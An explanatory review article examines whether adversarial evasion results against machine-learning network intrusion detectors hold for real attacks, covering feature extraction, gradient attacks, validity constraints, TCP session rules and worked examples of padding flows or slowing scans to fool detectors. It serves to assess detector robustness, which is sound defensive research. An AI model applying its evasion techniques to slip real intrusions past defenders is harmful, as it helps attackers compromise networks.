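# Do adversarial examples against machine-learning intrusion detectors transfer to real cyberattacks?

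## What is a machine-learning intrusion detector, and what would it take to evade one?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is a device or program that monitors traffic at a point in a computer network, often the gateway to the internet, and alerts an administrator when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with stored patterns of known attacks, called signatures. A machine-learning system (ML-NIDS) uses a model trained on earlier traffic to label new traffic as benign or malicious.

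Researchers have shown many times that small, deliberate changes to the numbers such a model receives can make it label an attack as harmless. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026), a review of 201 papers, found that researchers mostly made those changes in previously collected data. An intruder can't edit that data and has to send packets, which other people's equipment turns into numbers. How far the laboratory results carry over to real attacks depends a good deal on that conversion.

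### From packet to alert

Suppose an intruder who already controls one machine in an office network runs a port scan, which probes other machines to learn what services they offer. The scan sends packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header with addresses and control information. A router or switch passes copies of the packets to the detector. In the set-up that Verkerken and colleagues describe, software then groups the packets into flows, a model labels the flows, and a security operator decides what to do about any alert. The intruder can act only at the start of this chain, by choosing what to run on the controlled machine, and cannot change the packets after they leave it.

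A flow is a summary record of one exchange between two endpoints. It includes counts, sizes and timings, but not the content of the packets. In a port-scan example from Verkerken and colleagues, one record lists 650 bytes in eight packets going out and 513 bytes in seven packets coming back.

The model takes a feature vector, a list of numbers that a program called a feature extractor computes from the traffic. Extractors differ in what they count and when. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page, the institute's extractor, CICFlowMeter, works on whole flows. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward. A flow over TCP, the protocol that sets up a connection and confirms delivery, usually ends when the two sides close the connection. UDP has no connection to close, so the flow ends after a timeout, for instance 600 seconds. CICFlowMeter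 then computes more than 80 features, such as duration, packet and byte counts, packet lengths and the gaps between packets, many of them separately for each direction.

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that computes a new vector of 115 numbers each time a packet arrives, without waiting for the flow to end. The vector summarizes the recent traffic around the packet, because a packet on its own can be ambiguous. A request to open a TCP connection may come from an ordinary visitor, or it may be one of millions sent to overwhelm a server. The 115 numbers are 23 statistics, such as the mean and spread of packet sizes, the packet rate and the delays between packets, each computed over five time windows ranging from 100 milliseconds to a minute. Some of the statistics cover everything the sender has transmitted, some cover the traffic between the two machines,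 and some cover only the single connection. The weight of older packets shrinks by a factor of 2^(−λt), where t is the time since the last observation and λ sets how fast the weight decays.

The two designs pose different problems for an attacker. A flow-based detector turns each connection into one vector and can classify it only after the flow has ended. Kitsune scores every packet separately, and each packet also changes the statistics used to score later ones. Adding a delay to make one packet look normal may therefore make the next one look anomalous.

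Most detectors preprocess the vector before it reaches the model. Kitsune rescales each feature to a range from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values that occurred during training. This rescaling determines how much a change in traffic affects the model's input. If the longest flow in the training data lasted 600 seconds and the shortest close to zero, six extra seconds move the rescaled duration by only 0.01. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) stress that a change to the traffic has to survive preprocessing as well as extraction.

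### Two ways to train the model

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. An expert gathers benign and attack traffic and labels it, and training adjusts the model until it separates the two. The classifier learns only the classes in its training set. Mirsky and colleagues object that labelling is expensive, that attacks change, and that nobody can collect every kind of malicious traffic in advance.

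Anomaly detection needs no labelled attacks. Kitsune trains autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input through a narrow middle layer and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so its reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar the input is. For an input with n features x₁ … xₙ and a reconstruction y₁ … yₙ, the error is the root mean square √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²/n). Kitsune divides its 115 features among many small autoencoders and feeds their errors to a final one, which produces a single score. The simplest alarm threshold is the highest score from training multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1, and any score that reaches it triggers an alert. This method assumes that the training traffic contains no attacks.

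To evade a supervised classifier, an attack has to fall on the benign side of the boundary the model learned, and traffic unlike anything in the training data may fall there by accident. An anomaly detector is more likely to flag such unfamiliar traffic, so to evade it an attack has to resemble the ordinary traffic of that particular network, which an outsider may never have seen.

Either way, someone has to set the threshold for how suspicious an item must be before the detector flags it. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags by mistake. Because an analyst must look into each alarm, the false positive rate limits how sensitive a detector can be. Mirsky and colleagues report detection at a false positive rate of 0.001, and the cameras in their test network sent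 on average between 195 and 350 packets a second. If every flagged packet raised its own alert, each camera would set off a false alarm every three to five seconds. Operators therefore have good reason to raise the threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to stay below it.

The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malicious items that the detector misses after an attacker alters them. Suppose a detector flags 950 of 1,000 malicious flows, a detection rate of 95%. An attacker alters those 950, and the detector now flags only 190 of them. The other 760 evade it, so the evasion rate is 760 out of 950, or 80%. If the 50 flows it originally missed still go undetected, the detection rate falls to 19%. Papers report this same result sometimes as an evasion rate and sometimes as the reduced detection rate.

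### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls using one against a model already in operation an evasion attack, and lists network intrusion detection among the targets researchers have attacked. Poisoning attacks tamper with the model's training instead. NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, though some black-box attacks rely on submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between, and often assume that the attacker knows which features the detector computes and has data resembling its training data. NIST issued a draft of a new edition,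 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), in November 2026 and is taking comments until December 18.

Much of this research uses gradient attacks, the simplest of which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced for images by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For a model with parameters θ and an input x with correct label y, the loss J(θ, x, y) grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to x gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the input would increase the loss. FGSM moves every number in that direction by the same small amount ε, producing the altered input x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). For example, it adds ε to the duration if a longer duration would raise the loss, and subtracts ε from the average packet size if larger packets would lower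 it. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes together shift the model's internal score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε is fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. An iterative version, which takes several smaller steps while keeping the total change within ε, produces better results than the single step, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

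FGSM treats the input as a set of values that the attacker can change individually. That is close to true for a digital image, since the pixels are the picture. In an ML-NIDS, the defender's machines compute those values from network traffic, so the attacker can change them only indirectly. This is why a feature-space attack, which edits the feature vector directly, is distinguished from a problem-space attack, which alters the real object, here the traffic or the behaviour that produces it.

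### The data behind the experiments

Three public benchmark datasets recur in this literature. NSL-KDD is a set of connection records that the University of New Brunswick recommends as a repaired version of an older set, KDD'99, without its huge number of duplicates. Each record has 41 features, and the data come from synthetic traffic in a 1998 evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA, according to the *KDD Cup 1999* page of FKIE-CAD, a German research group. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days in July 2017 on a test network where software imitated 25 users while the dataset's makers ran attacks such as password guessing and denial of service, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the idea on a larger scale in Amazon's cloud, and the institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page lists 50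 attacking machines, 420 victim machines and 30 servers.

All three datasets have known flaws, but the important difference here is what a researcher can alter in each. The two CIC datasets contain both the captured packets and a table of flows that CICFlowMeter computed from them, so a researcher can edit either. NSL-KDD contains only the finished records, so a researcher who builds an adversarial example from it alone has no packets in which to check whether the edit makes sense.

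### Two meanings of "transfer"

In machine learning, "transfer" usually means that an example made against one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits with two networks, one ordinary and one trained to resist adversarial examples. The ordinary network misread 40.9% of the examples made against the resistant one, compared with about 1% of normal digits. Attackers who cannot inspect a detector can exploit transfer by training a surrogate model to stand in for it and computing gradients on the surrogate.

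Transfer to real attacks means that a laboratory evasion result holds for an attack that somebody carries out on a network. Transfer between models is a separate property, and neither guarantees the other. An altered vector might fool ten different models and still describe traffic that no machine could send. An intruder might also evade one detector by slowing down a scan but be caught by a different model. In papers that report high "transferability", the word nearly always refers to transfer between models, not to real attacks.

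### Five conditions for a working evasion

An evasion that works from end to end has to meet all of the following.

1. The model mislabels the feature vector. A feature-space experiment measures this and nothing else.

2. Some traffic produces that vector. Extraction runs from packets to numbers, and working backwards from a desired vector to packets may be impossible. No flow has an average packet longer than its longest packet, yet an attack that adjusts each feature separately can easily ask for one.

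3. The session survives. The machine at the other end must accept the altered packets and keep talking. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a receiver immediately discards packets whose headers are faulty.

4. The attack reaches its goal. A password-guessing attack must still deliver its guesses, and a flood must still overwhelm its target. elShehaby and Matrawy require working communication and working malice at the same time, because packets can arrive in perfect order and no longer do any harm.

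5. The defender's whole system misses it. Attackers face systems, as Verkerken and colleagues put it, and the model is only one component. Mirsky and colleagues themselves suggest running a signature-based detector alongside Kitsune, so an attack that the autoencoders pass may still match a stored pattern.

The last condition is harder to meet than a per-flow evasion rate suggests, even when the model is the only defence. An attack that needs 200 flows, each with an independent 98% chance of passing, would get all of them through less than 2% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since flows from the same tool resemble one another and tend to pass or fail together, so the true figure could be much higher. Finding out whether an attack would go unstopped therefore requires counting how many whole attacks get through, and knowing how many alerts it takes before an operator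 acts.

elShehaby and Matrawy add a further requirement, that a practical attack must be black-box. That is a sensible guess about who the attackers are, but it belongs in a different place. An insider with a copy of the model can meet all five conditions, and the defender is no better off for the attack having been white-box. Knowledge of the detector affects how likely an attacker is to find a working evasion and how much effort the search takes. Whether the evasion then works is a separate matter, and it is the one that the five conditions test.

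## Why is a changed feature vector not yet an attack?

A feature-space attack edits feature values directly, but an intruder can change those values only by sending different traffic. A real attack therefore requires traffic that the feature extractor would convert into the edited values, and sometimes no such traffic exists.

### From numbers back to packets

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes feature extraction as a function φ that turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). The object may be a program, a document or, here, a stretch of traffic. Working backwards from a vector to an object is called the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it is hard because φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, describes the same obstacle for programs.

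Feature extraction has no inverse because it discards information. A flow record that lists a mean packet length of 400 bytes does not preserve the order of long and short packets, so many different captures share one vector. Other vectors match no possible capture. Ten packets totaling 4,000 bytes must have a mean length of 400 bytes, so no flow can produce a vector that lists those totals with a mean of 300.

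FGSM uses derivatives to determine how to change each pixel of an image. An attacker has no comparable derivative linking small changes in traffic to changes in features, because traffic comes in whole packets and a packet count jumps from 10 to 11. Thresholds inside the feature extractor cause larger jumps. For example, a pause slightly longer than the flow timeout splits one flow into two, each with its own vector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes industrial detectors that compute features over time windows, x = g(W), where W contains the packets that arrive between t and t + T. A packet that arrives just after t + T falls into the next window, which changes both windows' vectors.

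Moving an attack's features towards those of real benign traffic can still produce an impossible vector. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the features of an attack flow towards the average of the benign flows. Suppose one benign flow has 10 packets and 4,000 bytes (mean packet length 400) and another has 2 packets and 200 bytes (mean packet length 100). Averaging each feature gives 6 packets, 2,100 bytes and a mean packet length of 250. But 2,100 bytes in 6 packets have a mean packet length of 350, so no real flow could have all three values. The study adds a step that pulls altered flows back into a plausible range, but according to the paper, an attacker may still be unable to generate them.

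### Constraints and side effects

For a two-class detector, the objective used by Pierazzi and colleagues reduces to f(x), the model's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign". An attack evades the model when f is below zero. A feature-space attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes f(x + δ), subject to constraints Ω on the feature values, such as a minimum and maximum for each. A problem-space attacker must find a transformation T of the traffic z itself. It succeeds if f(φ(T(z))) is below zero and the new traffic T(z) meets four kinds of constraint, together called Γ.

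Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make. An intruder can add or delay packets, but can't rewrite the server's replies. Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For a password-guessing attack, a test might check that the server still evaluates every guess. Plausibility means that a person inspecting the object finds nothing odd. Robustness to preprocessing means that no filter ahead of the model undoes the change. For example, a firewall might drop the attacker's filler packets before the detector counts them.

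Meeting these constraints usually moves features that the attacker had no wish to move. If δ* is the change the attacker wants, the altered traffic yields

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. They do not follow the gradient, so they may make the traffic look more benign or more malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection in numerical optimization. The feature-space attack lands on an ideal point outside the region of possible objects, and the attacker then has to settle for a point inside it. If the ideal point already had the lowest f that Ω allows, the real object can at best equal it. An attack with a wide margin may survive the loss, while one that had barely crossed the boundary may end up back on the malicious side.

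Evasion is still possible. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted code from benign apps into malicious ones and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app. They only added code, which left the malicious part intact. However, someone altering an app controls the whole file, while a network flow has someone else's machine at the other end.

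### Four extra packets

In a hypothetical flow, the attacker sends 10 packets totalling 4,000 bytes over 2 seconds, so the mean packet length is 400 bytes. A feature-space attack finds that the model would label the flow benign if the mean were 300 and every other feature stayed the same. The attack needs all of its original bytes, so the attacker adds 40-byte packets instead of shortening the existing ones. With k extra packets, the mean is (4,000 + 40k)/(10 + k). Three extra packets lower the mean to 317, and four lower it to 297.

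The table compares the original flow, the vector that the feature-space attack requires, and two ways of sending the extra packets. It covers only the attacker's side of the exchange and assumes that every original packet was 400 bytes long and that the first and last original packets mark the start and end of the flow.

| Feature | Original | Called for | Four packets added, same duration | Four packets added, same mean gap |
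|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Bytes | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,160 | 4,160 |
| Mean length (bytes) | 400 | 300 | 297 | 297 |
| Shortest packet (bytes) | 400 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of length (bytes) | 0 | 0 | 163 | 163 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Bytes per second | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 1,440 |
| Mean gap (seconds) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

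The vector in the "called for" column is impossible because its shortest packet is longer than its mean. The attacker can reach the target mean length, but only by changing other features. Sending the extra packets within the original two seconds raises the packet rate by 40% and shortens the gaps. Keeping the original gaps makes the flow last longer and lowers its byte rate by 28%. The attacker also can't set the gap statistics independently, because, as *NetDiffuser* (2026) points out, the mean, standard deviation and maximum all come from the same packet intervals.

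Whether the altered flow evades the model depends on what the model learned about these other features. If benign flows in the training data had varied packet lengths and attack tools sent uniform ones, the jump in standard deviation helps the attacker. If the model learned to associate short gaps with flooding, sending the packets closer together hurts the attacker. Adding more filler is risky because ten extra packets within the two seconds would bring the mean down to 220 but double the packet rate.

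The server may also acknowledge the extra packets, answer them or close the connection, and any of these changes the counts and sizes in the other direction. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, assumes that an attacker controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. Zaro therefore lets the attacker alter 42 of 82 flow features and holds the server's responses fixed. This is a reasonable account of what an attacker can choose, but the remaining features may still change on a real network.

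### Do the altered records make sense?

In *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial examples could be used in end-to-end attacks on real networks. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on NSL-KDD, altered the attack records in the test set with standard algorithms, then examined the altered records. A journal version with two newer datasets and fuller figures followed in 2022. Merzouk (2024) reprints it in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*.

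The algorithms distribute their changes across features differently. FGSM and its iterative version, the basic iterative method (BIM), shift nearly every feature by a small amount. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, which also alters nearly every feature. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) has three variants, which minimize the overall distance (L2), the largest single change (L∞) or the number of features changed (L0). The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) selects the most influential features, and it altered only two or three on average.

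Merzouk counted three kinds of invalid value. A number may fall outside the range found in the test data. A yes/no feature may hold something other than 0 or 1. And a record may belong to several categories at once, for instance to both Telnet and the chat protocol IRC, because preprocessing turns each category into its own yes/no feature and the algorithms alter these separately. These are the results on NSL-KDD, where the model detected 74.2% of the unaltered attack records:

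| Algorithm | Detection rate after alteration | Out of range | Non-binary value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 25.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 26.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C&W L2 | 24.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 0% |
| C&W L∞ | 37.6% | 73.7% | 75.5% | 28.3% |
| C&W L0 | 23.3% | 70.3% | 58.0% | 0.2% |
| JSMA | 25.8% | 0.01% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

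Some of the values are impossible. DeepFool produced a record in which the victim sent back minus 200 megabytes. On one of the newer datasets, FGSM gave a connection a duration of minus 22 seconds. On the other, C&W L0 set a packet's time-to-live field to 474, although that eight-bit field cannot exceed 255.

The detection rates before and after FGSM, 74.2% and 25.8%, add up to 100%. So do those on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015 (88.01% and 11.99%), and, to within rounding, those on CIDDS-001, from 2017 (99.52% and 0.47%). The algorithm probably reversed every label, so that the model now caught only the attacks it had originally missed. That would also explain why FGSM, BIM and JSMA gave nearly identical results, which Merzouk could not explain. If so, the evasion rate for attacks the model had originally caught was close to 100%, and a real intruder would have evaded detection even more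 often by not altering the attacks it had missed.

The shares of invalid records also call for caution. To compare the algorithms on equal terms, the experiment left out clipping, a routine step that cuts each value back to its permitted range. Clipping would have removed the negative durations, and rounding would have fixed many of the yes/no features. The range test is also strict enough to reject a possible connection because it lasts longer than any in the test set. The figure for JSMA varies between versions of the paper and between datasets. The 2020 paper found non-binary values in about 67% of its NSL-KDD records, while the later version found them in 32%. The later version also found them in 68% of records on UNSW-NB15 and under 1% on CIDDS-001.

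A record can pass all three tests and still be impossible. Merzouk names a fourth criterion, the links between features, but did not count violations of it. For example, a record of an SSH login over UDP breaks no range limit, but it is impossible because SSH runs over TCP. Merzouk therefore calls the criteria necessary but not sufficient, and argues that experiments on data alone cannot settle whether detectors are vulnerable. elShehaby and Matrawy observe that Merzouk's study covers only algorithms that edit feature vectors. It therefore doesn't show how well an attacker might do by starting from packets.

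NSL-KDD contains traffic from 1998, so it is a poor guide to today's networks. Merzouk used it mainly so that others could compare results. But FGSM, BIM and DeepFool also produced high shares of invalid records on both newer datasets.

### What later checks found

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, also used NSL-KDD, with seven algorithms and a more lenient validity test. They rounded yes/no features before checking them, then discarded any record whose protocol, service and connection status were inconsistent. Up to 80.3% of the examples were still invalid. Removing the invalid examples reduced the measured severity of the attack by between 52% and 99.8% for most algorithms. The filter can miss other invalid examples because it doesn't check whether byte counts, packet counts and durations agree.

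Discarding invalid examples also reveals little about an attacker who follows the rules from the start. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) introduced algorithms that build examples to obey such rules on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules from data. Their method starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that some real record breaks. If a dataset never contains a UDP flow with TCP flags, the method keeps the rule against that combination. A second program then adjusts each adversarial example until the example satisfies the remaining rules or the program reaches its limit on changes. Across network and phishing data, up to 82% of ordinary adversarial examples broke the learned rules, and enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy by as much as 34%.

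Rules learned this way describe only what the dataset contains. They can't distinguish a rare but legal combination that nobody recorded from an impossible one. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore study the least constrained attacker their method allows, so that the restrictions are, if anything, too loose. They also suggest that a system could discard examples that break the rules. In a working detector, truly impossible records would never reach this check, because the extractor can't compute them from any traffic.

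Zaro tested a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and applied the routine repairs that Merzouk had left out: clipping, rounding, and putting each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Even after these repairs, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke arithmetic relations among CICFlowMeter's features. This supports Merzouk's suspicion that the links between features are the harder problem. Enforcing the relations changed detection rates very little, whereas Grini and colleagues measured a sharp drop in severity. Even without that enforcement, Zaro's four detectors caught 90.9% to 99.7% of the altered flows at all but the largest allowance for change, so there was little evasion to prevent.

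### What a feature-space result can show

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω, because the feature vector of any traffic that evades the model is itself a successful feature-space example. A successful feature-space example doesn't guarantee a problem-space attack, because there may be no traffic with that vector. It would if the attacker could produce every change that Ω permits, which is roughly the case with pixels.

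The theorem is most useful to a defender when a search finds nothing. If no vector in a given set evades the model, then no traffic whose vector lies in that set evades it either. The defender can establish this worst-case bound without sending a packet, but only if the search is exhaustive and the set includes every vector that real traffic could produce.

An FGSM run that fails does not meet the first requirement, since a better algorithm might have succeeded. Zaro comes closer to meeting it for two detectors built from decision trees, where an exact search confirmed the high detection rates. The second requirement is harder to meet. The largest change Zaro allows lets a typical feature grow to about five times its original size, which Zaro describes as more a stress test than a realistic attack. In the worked example, four small packets raise the standard deviation of packet length from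 0 to 163 bytes, far beyond that limit, so Zaro's search would not cover the altered flow. It would also exclude any flow in which the server's replies had changed.

*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that a feature-space test also measures robustness to problem-space attacks, because every problem-space attack ends as a change in the feature vector. That is correct for a test that covers all the vectors real traffic can produce, but the paper's test used FGSM with changes of at most 0.1 per feature. An intruder has no reason to stay within that limit. Small limits make sense for images, where a person might notice a larger change, but nobody looks at flow records that way.

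A feature-space evasion rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate what attackers can achieve. Ennaji and colleagues use Pierazzi's formalism to explain the overestimates, which are probably the more common error, judging by the counts of invalid records. The rate can also be too low if a tight limit on each feature excludes attacks that are easy to carry out.

Some recent papers limit their claims to feature space. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered features without applying protocol rules and call the result "model-space vulnerability". *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) calls its test a feature-space stress test and does not assume that a packet trace exists for every vector. Such tests can still compare two models under the same conditions or reveal a feature that a model relies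 on too heavily. If a detector changes its classification when the mean packet length drops to 300, its owner can check whether this weakness matters by generating such traffic and running it through the extractor.

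## What must hold for altered traffic to stay a valid session and a working attack?

Running altered packets through the feature extractor shows whether the traffic produces the vector an attacker wants, but not whether the receiving machine would have continued the session or whether the attack would still have done any harm.

### Valid and coherent examples

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, use Slowloris to illustrate the problem. This attack ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping each one open as long as possible. In their example, the attacker sends a packet every 20 to 30 seconds, varying the interval so the traffic doesn't look scheduled. The server closes any connection silent for more than 30 seconds. Suppose an algorithm alters two features, the shortest and longest gaps between packets, and produces three versions that all fool the model.

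The version with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds still works as an attack, but the one with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds is harmless because the server closes the connection during the longest gap. The last version is impossible because its shortest gap, 26 seconds, is longer than its longest gap, 24 seconds.

Vitorino and colleagues call an example valid if it obeys the structure of its domain, and coherent if it also keeps the characteristics of its class of attack. An attacker needs both properties, but an example can fool the model without having them. The 26-and-24 flow is invalid, while the 18-to-32 flow is valid but incoherent.

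Coherence is harder to check than this definition suggests because it depends on the server's settings. The flow with the 32-second gap fails against one server but would work against another that waits a full minute, and the flow record alone doesn't show which server the attacker faced.

Few attack algorithms include either check. Vitorino and colleagues list 26 evasion methods used against intrusion detectors and mark five as potentially able to respect network constraints. Two of the five, JSMA and a one-pixel attack, come from image research and are marked only because they change few features. According to the review, both would still produce mostly harmless or impossible flows. Alatwi and Morisset (2021) reviewed 61 papers in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* and found no formal criteria for deciding whether an altered flow is realistic. Their own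 minimum requirements include much the same criteria as Merzouk's, and add that the attack must still work.

### Headers, sizes and arithmetic

At the lowest level, each field in a packet's header has a fixed size and a set of legal values. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that some protocol numbers are unassigned, so an algorithm that adds a small amount to the protocol feature may produce a number that matches no protocol.

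Headers also carry checksums, which the sender computes from the packet so that the receiver can detect corruption. If someone edits a length field in a recorded packet but leaves the old checksum, most receivers will drop the packet. An ordinary operating system fills in valid fields and correct checksums automatically, so these rules mostly affect people who edit recorded packets or build packets by hand. They hardly affect an intruder who changes how they run a normal program.

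Packets also have size limits. A TCP packet over IPv4 needs at least 40 bytes of headers, so the 40-byte filler packets in the earlier worked example were the smallest possible and carried no data. An Ethernet network normally carries at most 1,500 bytes per packet. If a feature-space attack calls for a mean packet length of 3,000 bytes, the sender has to split each packet in two, which doubles the packet count and leaves the mean at about half the target.

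When the extractor computes several features from the same packets, their values must be arithmetically consistent. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* enforces a few of these constraints: no negative values, whole numbers of packets and bytes, and no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes. It also keeps categorical features, such as the protocol, unchanged. These rules would reject a 400-byte flow with 500 retransmitted bytes, but they still allow 23 of the 29 features to change, and none ties the packet count to the byte count.

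A rule for valid traffic can also be too strict. elShehaby and Matrawy state that an attacker cannot make a flow longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, but this is true only if the number of packets stays the same. Ten packets spread over 2 seconds have nine gaps averaging 0.22 seconds, while twenty packets spread over 3 seconds have nineteen gaps averaging 0.16 seconds. A test that applied the rule without checking the packet count would reject traffic that anyone can send.

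Small numerical differences can undo an evasion. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made with FGSM against an autoencoder lost some or all of their effect after being saved as packet captures and read back in. Rounding may be part of the reason, since a model accepts any decimal number while a capture file stores whole bytes and timestamps of limited precision.

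### Keeping the session alive

In a TCP connection, both machines track a shared state. They exchange opening packets, number every byte they send and acknowledge what arrives. The receiver uses the numbers to restore the original order, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A data packet that arrives before the opening exchange belongs to no connection, so the receiver normally rejects it. Inserting 50 bytes in the middle of a recorded connection shifts the position of every later byte. Unless the editor renumbers the later bytes, the receiver gets two different pieces of data numbered for the same place in the stream.

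Even empty filler packets can affect the session, because a TCP packet without data normally serves as an acknowledgement. Several identical acknowledgements in a row are a standard sign of a lost packet, and the server may respond by resending data. If the filler contains data, TCP passes it to the application, which must be able to interpret it.

Altered traffic must also follow the application's rules. Suppose the header of a web request gives a body length of 200 bytes, and the attacker pads the body to 260 without updating the header. The server reads the first 200 bytes as the body and tries to read the other 60 as a new request, which will usually produce an error. A login server may require the user name before the password and close the connection if they come in the wrong order. Many servers also disconnect a client that waits too long or fails too often, which limits how much an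 attacker can slow down or add extra steps.

Encryption restricts who can change the content. With TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the receiver checks each encrypted record for tampering and ends the connection if the check fails, so a server would reject a recorded session whose encrypted bytes had been edited. An intruder at one end of the connection can still change the content before encrypting it, because the intruder's software holds the keys. Encryption also prevents most detectors from reading the content, which leaves them with sizes, timings and a few unencrypted fields.

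### The victim's replies and the network path

About half of a typical flow record describes what the other machine sent. elShehaby and Matrawy list the number of packets and bytes in that direction, and the gaps between packets, among the features that an attacker can't access. A port scan might look more like web browsing if each connection brought back several thousand bytes, but a closed port usually answers with one short refusal, and the scanner can't make that reply longer.

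"Can't access" is slightly too strong, because an attacker can influence the server's replies without setting them directly. For example, requesting a longer page from a web server brings more bytes back. How much influence the attacker has depends on the service. But an experiment that edits the replies freely assumes that the attacker controls somebody else's machine.

The network between the two machines also makes uncontrolled changes to the traffic. It delays packets, loses some and delivers others out of order. When TCP resends lost data, the detector may count 15 packets in a flow that the attacker planned with 14. An evasion therefore needs some margin. The Slowloris flow with a longest gap of 28 seconds can absorb a delay of nearly two seconds, but a flow planned with a gap of 29.9 seconds could fail under ordinary network delay. The flow also needs some distance from the model's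 decision boundary, because one that lands just on the benign side may land on the other side the next time it is sent.

Other people's traffic can change an attacker's feature values when features cover more than one connection. Some NSL-KDD features, for example, count connections to the same destination over a two-second window, whoever opened them. An attacker could send the same packets twice and get two different feature vectors because the server was busier the second time.

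### What the attack is for

An attack can keep its session open and still accomplish nothing. What it has to preserve depends on its purpose.

A flooding attack works only if it sends enough traffic to overwhelm the target. Suppose a server fails at 10,000 requests a second, which an attacker can reach with 100 machines sending 100 requests a second each. If the detector flags any machine that sends more than five requests a second, the attacker can evade it by slowing each machine to five, but then needs 2,000 machines, twenty times as many, to make the server fail.

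A scan works only if the target replies, so an alteration that prevents replies defeats it. It usually doesn't have to be fast. Testing 1,000 ports at one every ten minutes takes about a week, and an attacker may not mind waiting. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) counts timing as a separate difficulty, because the delays an evader adds must also go unnoticed. Whether they do depends on the detector, since a very slow scan may look odd to one that tracks traffic over a week but be invisible to one that tracks only the last minute.

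An injection attack hides database commands in input such as a web form, and it works only if the database executes them. elShehaby and Matrawy expect that changing the content of such a packet will most likely destroy its purpose. That holds for an algorithm that alters bytes without regard to their meaning, but a person who knows the database language can often write the same command in another way.

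These examples show why distance from the original traffic is a poor measure of realism. Raising the longest Slowloris gap from 28 to 32 seconds changes the traffic only slightly but breaks the attack, while a scan stretched from a minute to a week still works. *PLAA* (2026) similarly argues that compliance with protocol rules matters more than similarity to the original. But compliance alone doesn't guarantee a working attack, since the 32-second flow breaks no protocol rule.

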